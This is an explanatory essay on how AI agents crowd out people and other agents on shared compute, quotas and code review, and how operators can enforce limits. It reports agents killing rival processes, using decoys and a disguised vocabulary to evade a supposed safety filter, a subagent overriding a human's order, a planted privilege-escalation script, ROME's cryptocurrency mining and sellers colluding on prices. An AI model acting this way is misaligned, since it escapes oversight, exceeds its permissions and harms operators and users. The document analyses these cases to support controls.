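An agent gains a great deal if it alone speeds up. When all the agents speed up, each again gets one place in twenty, the system has to handle thirty times the traffic, and the person's share falls to a thirtieth of what it was. The person could catch up only by using a program too.

In this case of crowding, no agent removed another's job, and Anthropic mentions no rule against frequent requests. The figures come from a single run, and they do not show how much capacity the flood of requests wasted, because the system might have had room for only 117 jobs anyway. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same queue with a limit on how often each agent may request a job and compare the number of jobs accepted.

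Testing for hoarding would require a different experiment, in which agents could keep a resource after they had finished with it and the researcher varied how hard it was to get back. An agent that kept idle machines only when replacements were scarce would be responding to the risk of losing them, whereas one that kept them even when it could get them back immediately might just have neglected to clean up.

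*Agents of Chaos*, a study that ran from 2 to 22 February 2026, reports a harmful case in which a server ran out of resources outside such a designed contest.

Copies of one model make a flood more likely because they tend to settle on the same tactic. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a project to build a game, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. The researchers expect agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly than this, because their instructions and histories will vary more, but still more uniformly than people.

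### What a shared forum can and cannot do

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for using a resource. Its own tests give some reason for optimism when the agents have compatible goals. In one, 45 agents with separate virtual machines and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. A group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents of the same model found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But around half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the parts both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

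Agents in that test did not depend on one another's work. In another Anthropic test they did, and the forum was not enough to coordinate them. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, again with separate machines and a forum, but with a shared code repository. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and most were never merged into the main version, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged far more of their work by keeping largely to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still merged most of its changes.

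The article mentions no sabotage in either project, in contrast to the migration test. The agents in these projects had compatible goals, separate machines and a place to talk, while the migrating agents had conflicting goals and could lock one another out of the server. The comparison cannot show which difference mattered most, but it suggests that whether the same models interfere with one another can depend on how somebody sets up their work.

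A forum also lets agents agree on things that hurt outsiders. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave between three and eight sellers the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and they matched one another's prices to the penny even when they could see only a public list. The OpenAI agents that the Cooperative AI Foundation discusses used a message board to share exploits, which made the group more capable than its members alone. If the six agents in the hypothetical pool of 100 calls agreed on their shares through a forum, the support desk would need a say in the forum or a share that the agents could not negotiate away.

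### Mythos 5 agents in one directory

Agents at Anthropic came into conflict by accident before the migration test appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety report from June, describes agents solving maths problems. A faulty setup sometimes started several of them in the same working directory, where they shared files, utilities and request limits. Anthropic saw many of them end other agents' processes and try to protect their own. They gave new processes disguised names, launched what they called decoys and wrote background scripts to kill duplicates.

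Anthropic's account of its own model is fairly candid but contains few numbers. Anthropic reports one such incident and does not state how many agents took part, how many processes they killed or how many of the maths problems went unsolved. It also does not separate the effects of the different shared resources. An agent whose files keep changing has a reason to stop whoever is changing them even if plenty of request quota is left, so the incident is weak evidence of a fight over quota in particular.

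Some of what the agents did may have started as housekeeping. An agent that finds a second copy of its own script running in its directory could reasonably conclude that an earlier attempt had failed to shut down, and programmers routinely kill such leftover processes. The decoys are harder to explain that way, because an agent has no use for a decoy unless it thinks something is trying to kill its processes. But an agent also has to keep its process running to finish its maths problem. Protecting the process is what the theory of instrumental convergence would predict, but an agent would also do it if it treated the interruptions as one more obstacle to the task. The record is not enough to tell these explanations apart, because the agents had no chance to take anything that was not in their way.

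Some agents wrongly concluded that a safety filter was killing their processes because of certain keywords in their reasoning. No such filter existed, but they adopted what they called a "disguised vocabulary" to get round what they took to be a safeguard. This is the most worrying detail because people who supervise agents often rely on reading their reasoning, and a dispute over a shared directory gave these agents a motive to make theirs harder to read.

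The same mistake may help explain why these agents fought, while Mythos 5 agents in the migration test nearly always made peace. Agents can agree to a truce only if they know about each other. The migrating agents could find one another's accounts, programs and messages on the server, but an agent that blames a filter has no reason to write to other agents. The two groups may also have run different versions of the model, because Anthropic used several versions internally before the release.

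Anthropic found the incident through automated monitoring of most of its internal traffic, and calls such fights very rare. How rare they are depends heavily on how often agents share a workspace. If one run in 100,000 put agents in the same directory by mistake, monitoring would find fights in only 0.001% of runs, even if every shared directory led to one. The migration test is more relevant to an operator who deliberately puts many agents on one machine. Conflict was the normal result in that test, although its contradictory instructions made conflict much more likely.

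The monitoring found other cases in which Mythos 5 exceeded its permissions. In one, a subagent edited a running job on the authority of its supervising agent, although both agents had noted that the human had told them not to. In another, the model could not edit the files its task required, so it planted a script that would give the model access the next time a process with higher privileges ran it, and then delete itself. The model told the user what it had done. Both acts were attempts to complete an assigned task, and Anthropic found few examples of even debatable behaviour that the model undertook entirely on its own initiative. The general pattern in this model is therefore closer to overzealous work than to independently seeking resources.

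The distinction may be little comfort to a user whose job an agent has just altered. The subagent's case also shows how an instruction can stop being followed as it passes down a chain of agents. The human's order not to touch the job was in the agents' context, but it failed because the subagent accepted a different order from an agent above it. A permission check on the job itself would have applied whichever order the subagent followed.

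Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them for a task. If the true rate were just under that limit and attempts were independent, about 2% of runs with 200 completions would contain at least one attempt. The real share is probably lower, because the rate may be well below the limit and one run can produce many attempts. Still, an operator who wants to know how often an agent will try to get round restrictions during a task needs a rate per run.

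### ROME and the cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an open-source agent model that an Alibaba-affiliated team built on the Qwen3 models, misused the team's training servers. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from those servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins.

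The developers first suspected faulty network settings or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, so they compared the alert times with the training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs, the developers found that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

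*Let It Flow* reports that the agent diverted GPUs from the team's own work to cryptocurrency mining, which left less capacity for training and raised costs. The agent also made an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the network. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the developers state that the tasks did not require such behaviour within the intended sandbox.

The paper therefore does not support press claims that the agent wanted more computing power to finish its work. Mining uses computing power to earn money, so its immediate effect was to leave less for everything else. An agent could in principle sell the coins and rent more machines, but the developers report no sale, rental or sign of such a plan. They call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The term is awkward because an instrumental act serves a goal,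 while a side effect does not. Their statement that the tasks did not require mining fits "side effect" better than "instrumental".

The mining is unlikely to have been an attempt to remove an obstacle to the coding tasks. A maths agent that kills a duplicate process removes something that may be interfering with its answer, but nothing in the account suggests that running a miner would help with the coding tasks. The attempts to reach other parts of the network are less clear, because an agent that is missing a file or a software package might look for it there.

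Exploration is a more plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning has a model try many actions and strengthens those that lead to reward, so rare actions will turn up if there are enough attempts. ROME's training used more than a million trajectories (records of an agent's actions and their results). An action with a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each trajectory would appear about ten times in a million on average, even if it were never rewarded.

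Training could then have made the mining more common by accident. If an episode included some mining and also solved its task, the reward for the solution might have reinforced the mining too. If so, the violations should have become more frequent as training went on. The developers saw no clear pattern over time, which is mild evidence against steady reinforcement, but the alerts came from several runs and the account includes no plot of their frequency.

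Imitation could explain why the agent mined coins rather than wasting the GPUs in some other way. Mining on other people's servers is a common computer crime, and a model that has read a great deal of code and security writing has probably come across the commands. Exploration may also have played a part, since the agent made many attempts and could have tried the commands in one of them. Without the transcripts, this remains an inference from how such models learn.

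The agent may instead have run somebody else's mining program without recognising it. Coding agents download and run a lot of outside software, and criminals sometimes hide miners in it. The developers wrote that the agent took steps that "led to" the network activity, which is compatible with this explanation, but their reference to unauthorised repurposing of GPUs suggests they thought the agent had set up the mining itself. The commands from one mining episode would probably be enough to show which happened.

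The agent's actions very likely set off the traffic, because two separate systems, the firewall and the training logs, recorded matching times. The scale is much less certain. The account doesn't give the number of episodes, the GPU-hours or the amount of money involved, so the agent could have used one GPU for ten minutes or a hundred for a week. The only source is the team that ran the servers, which described the incident while explaining why it created new safety training data, and a striking example was useful for that purpose.

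The incident is informative about controls even if the motive remains uncertain. *Let It Flow* says that ROCK, the system that manages ROME's sandboxes, restricts each sandbox's network access and sets guardrails on resources. Either these controls were not fully in place when the alerts began, or they did not stop the behaviour. The first warning came from a firewall outside the training system. The measures of training progress showed no sign of trouble, so a team watching only those measures might have kept paying for the mining.

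A case that involved money directly could be better evidence that an agent gathers resources for later use. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, has asked Anthropic how one of its models "attempted to obtain funds" and how close it came to succeeding. The letter concerns three security incidents that Anthropic identified in a review of 141,006 runs. The question does not establish that the model tried to obtain funds. If it did, it may have been seeking money for its task, following a familiar script or acting on instructions that made the attempt reasonable. The letter also asks for the prompts and for what the models' reasoning showed, which are the records most likely to explain what happened.

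## What deployed services show about agents and human users

Developers found out about the maths agents and ROME because they could read their own logs. Companies that serve the public publish much less detail, mainly how much traffic they carry, when they limit it and which customers the limits cover. These records often show that people lost service and who decided to limit it, but seldom whether agents were the cause.

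### OpenRouter's token counts

OpenRouter passes requests from its customers' software to models from many companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that in August 2026 agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens on the platform and people 1.4 trillion. These figures are seven-day averages, and almost certainly amounts per day. Together they would come to 261 trillion tokens over 30 days, close to the monthly total of about 250 trillion given in Sacra's investor research, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. If they were weekly amounts, the total would be less than 40 trillion a month.

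OpenRouter uses the activity on each API key (the credential a program uses to get access) to infer who is behind the traffic. It combines seven signals into a score, including how often a key's requests call tools, how many turns its conversations have and how long the gaps between them are. It then uses the score to classify the key as agentic, mixed or human. A key gets one label even if its owner uses it for several purposes. Traffic in the mixed category grew 4.7-fold between February and August, so the agents' true lead depends partly on how much of that traffic comes from agents and how much from people.

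The label also doesn't show whether anyone is waiting for the answer. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and watches it work, the tokens count as the agent's even though a person is waiting for the result.

More than 85% of the agents' tokens come from cached prompts, which the provider has already processed and kept, and which cost far less than new text. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one, the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens cost as much as 1.7 trillion uncached ones. That is 1.2 times the cost of the human tokens if none of those are cached, and 2.2 times if half are. The gap in cost may therefore be much smaller than the fivefold gap in tokens.

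Cached text takes up memory on or near the chips for as long as the provider keeps it. Memory for AI chips is already scarce, so an agent with a long history can leave less memory for other users even when rereading that history costs it little.

The chart shows no sign that agents drove people off OpenRouter. Agent use overtook human use in February, when both must have been about half a trillion tokens a day. Since then, agent use has grown 14-fold and human use 2.8-fold. But the chart counts only tokens that the service delivered, so it leaves out people who gave up after a failed request and any further growth in human use that would have happened with more capacity.

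OpenRouter is also only one platform, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that publicised the chart, is one of its investors. Customers of OpenAI's own API were using 15 billion tokens a minute in late March, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April 2026 article by two Wall Street Journal reporters in the Hindustan Times. That is 21.6 trillion a day, more than twice what agents and people together used on OpenRouter five months later.

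### Peak hours and outside agents at Anthropic

People lost service in early 2026, when demand for computing power exceeded supply. Anthropic's API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, according to the Hindustan Times article. That amounts to about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% availability that software companies typically promise.

The article plausibly links the shortage to a surge in demand for agents, but it does not trace any particular outage to them. Anthropic was growing very fast overall, with annualised revenue rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. Retries may also have lengthened some of the outages, as they did in many of the metastable failures that Huang and colleagues collected.

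Anthropic first tried to persuade customers to work outside peak hours. Its subscribers have an allowance for each five-hour session and a weekly limit. *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) describes an offer that doubled the session allowance from 13 to 28 March outside the weekday peak of 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. Before the offer ended, Anthropic also tightened session limits during peak hours, so customers on the free, Pro and Max plans used up their session allowance faster at those times. Their weekly limits stayed the same.

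After days of complaints, an Anthropic employee explained the change on X and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). These users had to wait or stop. Many of them would have been at work, since the peak covers the morning on the American east coast and the afternoon in Britain.

The limit applied equally to people typing questions and people running agents. One customer in the Hindustan Times article complained of reaching the limit in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after about 45 minutes. The effect depended on the size of the customer's plan. Pro subscribers felt the change most, while only about 2% of customers on Max 20x, which has a much larger allowance, would notice a real difference. If heavy users of agents had mostly bought the larger plan, the limit would have fallen mainly on people who had contributed less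 to the congestion.

Anthropic's next step did single out some agents. From 4 April, subscribers could no longer use a flat-rate plan with outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets agents run continuously. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Customers could keep using the tools if they paid by usage. The Next Web (2026) reported that this would cost some of them up to 50 times as much as before.

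Cherny's explanation makes economic sense but is incomplete. A $20 subscription can cover someone who asks questions for an hour a day but not a program that runs all night. But Claude Code is also an agent, and it stayed on the flat-rate plans, so the rule separated other developers' agents from Anthropic's own. As Axios points out, this also gave the company more control over its prices and margins. Axios says heavy agent use can reduce availability for everyday users, but doesn't report how much availability improved after the restriction.

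OpenAI made a more drastic choice and closed its video-generation app, Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and enterprise products. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over what it could not pursue. Sora's users lost the whole service after managers judged that the chips were worth more elsewhere, and this did not require any agent to misbehave or even exhaust a quota.

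### Chat and agents on one allowance

A subscriber's own agent can also use up the allowance that the subscriber needs for chat. According to Zed, which makes a code editor that works with Claude, Anthropic planned to move some agent use to a separate allowance on 15 June 2026. Chat and Claude Code's standard interface would keep the existing limits. Outside tools and agents that customers built with Anthropic's software kit would draw on a monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the subscription. Once the credit ran out, chat would continue, but those tools and agents would stop unless the customer had agreed to pay extra.

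The change would have capped the agents and protected their owner's conversations, but it would also have made agents much more expensive for heavy users, which was Zed's main complaint. Anthropic paused it on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that third-party apps and agents made with the kit still drew on subscription limits at that point. Some outside tools were therefore still using the plans ten weeks after the April restriction.

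In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans. Customers can keep their agents' usage apart from their own chats by running the agents on these credits with a separate key. Otherwise, an agent that signs in with the plan itself uses the same allowance as its owner's chats.

OpenAI moved towards a shared allowance, first tightening the limits on its cheaper plan. In August 2026 it brought back a five-hour limit for Plus subscribers who used Codex, its coding agent, or Work, its agent for longer office tasks. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT, said that the limit would "smoothen the load on our compute" and stop casual users from accidentally spending a week's allowance at once, tbreak reports. Subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans still had only weekly limits, according to Android Authority, so customers who paid more waited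 less, as they did at Anthropic.

Until December, chat had its own allowance, and OpenAI told Business customers that their chat limits were separate from their use of Work and Codex. The new rules, set out in OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, give Plus, Pro and Business customers one allowance for chat, Work and Codex, measured in tokens. Chat in Instant mode does not count towards it. OpenAI expected most users to wait for a reset no more often than before, but Keverenge (2026) points out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that the company did not disclose the size of the new allowance.

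The exemption for Instant chat lets people keep using basic chat after an agent has used up everything else, but it doesn't cover more demanding questions. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* gives the example of someone who does research in ChatGPT and occasionally experiments with Codex, and whose two activities now compete for the same tokens.

Complaints followed quickly. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a Plus subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that rate the whole allowance would last 28 minutes, leaving a wait of more than four and a half hours. But this customer was using ChatGPT to analyse files and was not competing with a coding agent. OpenAI had also just corrected what Sottiaux called a "billing mistake", which by itself could make customers reach their limit up to 40% faster. The complaints show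 that some people ran out sooner than they expected, but not how much of this came from combining the two allowances.

In this case the agent and the person usually have the same principal. If a subscriber starts a long Codex job at nine and has too little allowance left for a difficult question at ten, that is because the subscriber chose to start the job and OpenAI chose to count both activities toward one limit. The agent may have used only what the job required.

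### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best measurements of pressure on people come from the software company that He and colleagues studied, because its records cover the reviewers as well as the agents. Monthly pull requests per active developer, merged or not, rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more developers were also active, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of code reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

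The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, these percentages hide how much people were still doing. The table applies them to 100 pull requests at the start and the 310 that replaced them:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
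| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. Written comments grew only as fast as the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have already been giving as much close attention as they could, and the extra pull requests got a quick approval, an automated review or both.

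Developers waited longer too. He and colleagues compared pull requests that carried the company's AI label with others by the same person in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, labelled pull requests took 22% longer from first commit to merging or closing. The gap may partly reflect the difficulty of the changes, which the study could not fully measure. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically, which would have made the measured delay smaller than it would have been with human review alone.

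The AI tools caused only part of the extra load. In the study's main estimate, they account for a 1.46-fold increase in each developer's output, though two stricter statistical methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The rest of the rise happened across the whole company and could have other causes. The push to send more work to reviewers came from the company's own target, not from a decision by the agents.

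Studies disagree on whether AI-generated code takes more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds after accounting for the size of the change. The AI-labelled changes in their study were typically larger (66 lines against 41), so part of the 11.8% may come from bigger changes. Both studies suggest more work for reviewers, through extra rounds in the first and longer reviews in the second.

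*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers about automated review, an obvious way to relieve human reviewers. Many valued its speed and its help in deciding what to look at first, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with reviews. This is weak evidence that the tools fail, because teams that were already overwhelmed may have been the first to adopt them. Still, it suggests that operators should not count on automated review to free up people's attention.

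Some operators have stopped trying to preserve human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Under this rule no reviewer can be overloaded, and a dashboard would show an empty review queue, but the company has to rely on tests and other checks to do the reviewers' job.

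### Open-source maintainers

A company can weigh its developers' output against its reviewers' time because it pays for both. In an open-source project, the person who runs the agent gets the credit for an accepted change, while a maintainer, who may be a volunteer, does the review, so contributors have less reason to limit how many changes they submit.

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for reviews and each review takes half an hour, so they can handle 20 changes a week. If people submit 15 changes written by hand and 15 made with agents each week, the queue grows by 10 a week. After ten weeks it holds 100 changes, and a newcomer's first contribution waits five weeks for an answer, even if the newcomer has never used an agent.

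Many real projects have responded by changing which contributions they accept. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research linking AI-generated contributions to greater review pressure and defensive practices in open-source projects. The projects' new policies generally still allow AI assistance, but require contributors to disclose it, involve a person and take responsibility for the result. In the example, a rule that prevented 10 of the 15 agent-made changes from being submitted would stop the queue from growing.

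Disclosure alone may not reduce maintainers' work. According to the same summary, projects with such policies have more disclosure but also more extensive discussion during review. Maintainers may look harder at a change once they know an AI wrote it, or the projects that adopt such policies may already have had careful reviewers.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also describes research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. When people took part, they often directed the agent instead of inspecting the code themselves. An unreviewed change takes up none of a maintainer's time, but it may leave a contributor waiting indefinitely, which is starvation if the project keeps reviewing other changes.

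These studies measure reviews and policies, but they do not separate changes that an agent submitted by itself from changes that a person wrote with an AI tool and then submitted. The difference matters for any remedy because a limit on automated accounts would stop an agent that opens pull requests all night, but not a hundred people who each submit one change they have barely read.

### What the extra output cost

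The company in He and colleagues' study also shows how quickly spending can grow without a cap. Its average Claude Code bill rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 20 times as much. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold. That figure excludes the company's other main coding tool and the reviewers' time.

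This company had no limit on tokens, so nobody lost access. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month. On an account with that cap, one developer spending at the April 2026 average would reach it around the 18th of the month. Ten such developers would reach it on the second day, cutting off everyone on the account.

The study cannot show how much of the growth in spending came from heavier use, larger changes or newer models, and it contains no evidence that agents exceeded their permissions.

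Individual subscribers face the same problem on a smaller scale. When the shared ChatGPT allowance runs out, a customer can wait, buy credits or move to a more expensive plan. TechRadar quotes one commenter who said that a $4 pack of credits bought about one more prompt. That is a single complaint about one kind of work, but customers cannot easily check beforehand how much work a pack of credits will cover, because the cost depends on the model and the task. Asking the agent for an estimate may not help much, because the models that Bai and colleagues tested forecast their own use poorly.

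### More capacity, higher prices and idle hours

A shortage of computing power can be temporary, as Anthropic's peak-hour limit illustrates. In May the company agreed to use all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre, which would supply more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. It immediately doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans and ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max customers, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Some of the people who had lost access in March therefore got it back within about two months.

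The relief was narrower than the original restriction. The March limit covered free accounts, but the May notice does not mention them. The notice promised higher limits for Claude Code and the API, both of which agents use heavily. So more capacity can help people who use agents before it helps people who only chat.

J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Wall Street Journal that new data centres take too long to build and that other customers had already claimed the power available through 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip maker Micron expects memory shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028. Memory manufacturers are serving AI data centres first, so people may pay more for ordinary computers because of agents they never use.

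Raising prices eases a shortage faster than building more capacity. When OpenClaw users had to pay for what they used, they had a reason to run fewer agents or switch to cheaper models, and some considered running models on their own machines. But higher prices favour those who can pay, so a trading firm's agents can outbid a charity's helpline even if the helpline's callers need the service more. To protect those callers, the provider or operator would have to reserve capacity for people.

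When work can wait, moving it to off-peak hours is the least disruptive option. Anthropic's weekday peak covers 30 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that checks old files or prepares a report for Monday can run in the other 138. Anthropic's March promotion gave customers extra allowance for using off-peak hours. An operator who uses this method should spread out the start times, because a thousand agents that all wait until 11 a.m. Pacific would create a new peak then.

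Reviewers have no idle capacity of this kind, because the hours when they are not working are their own. In He and colleagues' study, some work moved into evenings and weekends, as the share of developers' activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the extra output.

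## How hard limits and reservations are built

The session limits that Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026 restricted how much each customer could use, but did not guarantee that a person would get an answer at a particular moment. To guarantee that, an operator has to set capacity aside and keep agents from using it.

### Four ways to divide a resource

Caps, reservations, priorities and proportional shares guarantee different things:

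| Rule | What a user can count on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | No other user will take more than its own cap | The caps may add up to more than there is |
| Reservation | A fixed amount, whatever others demand | The amount may be too small, or may sit idle |
| Priority | Service before anyone of lower rank | Users of low rank may starve |
| Proportional share | A fraction of whatever is available | The fraction shrinks as more users become active |

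Linux, the operating system on most servers, offers versions of several of these through control groups. A control group is a set of processes whose use of processors, memory and other resources the system manages together. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each group can have a weight, which is 100 by default, and receives a share of processor time equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all active groups. If a support desk's software and six agents each have a weight of 100, the desk gets a seventh of the processor time when all seven are busy. Raising the desk's weight to 300 gives it a third, but that share falls when another agent starts.

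A cap on each agent protects people only if the caps together leave room for them. If six agents may each make 20 calls a minute, they can use up a pool of 100 before any agent reaches its cap. With caps of 12, they can make at most 72 calls, which leaves at least 28 for everyone else. A seventh agent with the same cap would reduce that to 16, so the operator has to redo the sum whenever someone adds an agent. Linux does not check the total for caps, so they can add up to more than the machine has.

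Reservations must add up to no more than the capacity *C*:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *C*.

Linux applies this rule to settings it calls allocations, and a combination that breaks it is invalid. Linux doesn't apply the rule to a weaker setting, called a protection, so an operator can promise groups more of a resource than exists. The groups then share what is available.

### Dividing the pool of 100 calls

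*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to the invented pool of 100 calls. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed amount of API credit that resets daily. No agent has a reason to save credit, so the team runs out well before the reset, and even the agents that used little have to stop.

The report comes from Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute. The country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it and released it in August as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute. Its recommendations are expert advice and do not commit the government to any course of action.

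Reid and colleagues recommend that the shared system itself enforce prices, quotas or rationing. They argue that voluntary restraint fails when several organisations share a resource, because those whose agents hold back soon lose out to the rest. Within a single organisation, the operator can simply impose the limits. It could divide the pool like this:

| User | Calls a minute |
|---|---|
| Support desk | 20 |
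| Monitoring and stop commands | 5 |
| Six agents, 10 guaranteed to each | 60 |
| Spare, to lend | 15 |
| Total | 100 |

At normal demand, the desk makes its 20 calls, the agents make 60 and the limits have no effect. In the surge described earlier, demand rose to 150 calls and each call had a 67% chance of getting through. With the reservations, 75 of the agents' 130 calls get through, as do all 20 of the desk's.

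The reservations don't stop the retry cascade among the agents. The agents normally make 60 calls and have room for 75, so if each failed call leads to two new ones, their backlog will keep growing once more than 15 calls fail. The surge causes 55 failures, so the backlog would keep growing, but the desk could go on working.

The desk should also have first claim on the 15 spare calls, because a reservation equal to average demand is often too small. If the desk averages 20 calls a minute and the calls arrive independently at random, it will need more than 20 in about 44% of minutes. With the spare calls it can make 35 and will run short in fewer than one minute in a thousand.

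The operator needs a similar table for every quantity the provider limits. If there is also a limit on tokens, the agents could use it up with 60 very long calls, and the desk would be unable to make its 20 calls. Reservations inside the pool cannot help when the provider runs short of capacity.

Something other than the agents has to enforce the table. The operator could route every call through a gateway, a program that holds the only copy of the provider's key, counts the calls and refuses those over the limit. If an agent also had the key, it could bypass the gateway. If it could edit the gateway's settings, it could change the reservations, so they would be no stronger than an instruction in its prompt.

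Where possible, a stop command should work without calling a model. On Linux, an administrator can end every process in a control group and its sub-groups with a single command, even if those processes are starting new ones. Another command freezes them instead, but a frozen agent keeps its memory and any locks it holds, so other agents may end up waiting for it.

### Token buckets

A gateway can enforce a rate with a token bucket, in which the tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models process. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute until it is full. Each call takes one token, and a call that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. Over *t* minutes, an agent can use the tokens that were there at the start, at most *b*, and the *rt* that arrive. The number of calls therefore cannot exceed

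*b* + *rt*.

With *r* = 10 and *b* = 20, the agent can make at most 20 + 10 × 5 = 70 calls in five minutes. Over a whole day the first 20 hardly matter, and the agent averages at most about 10 calls a minute.

Allowing bursts suits agents, which may read for several minutes and then launch ten searches at once. But the bursts of several agents can easily coincide, for example if a timer starts them all at nine o'clock. An agent with a full bucket can make 30 calls in a minute, so six agents can make 180, even though their refill rates add up to only 60 a minute. If each bucket held only two tokens, the six could make at most 72 calls in any minute, which fits within the 75 that the desk and monitoring leave.

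Token buckets would also help with the earlier job queue, where 20 agents each asked for a place 30 times a second and a person who asked once every ten seconds got 0.017% of the places. If a bucket held each agent to one request every ten seconds, the person would get 4.8%, the same share as each agent.

### Budgets for sub-agents

Equal shares stop being fair to people when agents can start other agents. Suppose the pool gives the same share to every identity, meaning every account or credential that makes calls. The desk and the six agents are seven identities and get 14.3 calls each. If each agent starts eight sub-agents, there are 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 identities, and the desk's share falls to 1.8 calls even though no agent has exceeded its own share.

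This rule also rewards agents for starting sub-agents. If only one of the six starts eight sub-agents, there are 15 identities, and that agent and its sub-agents together get 60 of the 100 calls.

Limits must therefore attach to the principal. The six agents have the same principal, so one limit of 75 calls covers them and everything they start. Within that limit, each agent's guaranteed 10 calls also have to cover its sub-agents. An agent could keep two calls and give one to each of eight sub-agents, but a ninth would have to take its call from the others. In general,

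parent's own share + sum of children's budgets ≤ parent's budget.

A spending budget works the same way, except that it does not refill. If a parent agent has $50 and gives eight sub-agents $5 each, it has $10 left, plus whatever they return unspent.

Linux control groups apply this principle to caps. A user who receives a group can create sub-groups and divide its resources among them, but nothing in them can exceed the original group's limits. The user also cannot move a process out of the group to avoid those limits.

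Operators need to take more care with Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness* describes how the central server divides its capacity among "flows" of requests, which an operator can separate by user. It recommends giving each copy of a controller (a program that manages part of the system) its own username, so that the server handles the copies separately. If sub-agents were also given their own usernames, an agent with eight of them would get nine turns instead of one.

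Extra flows can crowd out a person who sends very little. The server assigns each flow a few queues at random, and heavy flows block a light one when they fill all of its queues. In one example from Kubernetes, each flow gets 12 of 32 queues. One heavy flow almost never blocks a light one, but four have an 11% chance of doing so and 16 have a 99% chance. If each flow gets 6 of 1,024 queues, the chance with 16 heavy flows is about 1 in 2.2 million.

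Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent and sub-agent its own identity, so that investigators can tell which one acted, and linking every identity to an accountable owner. Agents can still share a budget, because the log can record the individual agent while the gateway counts its usage against the owner's budget. Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on how many sub-agents run at once and what they consume, time limits after which agents shut down, and stop commands that pass from an agent to its sub-agents. Without these, sub-agents may keep using resources after their parent has stopped.

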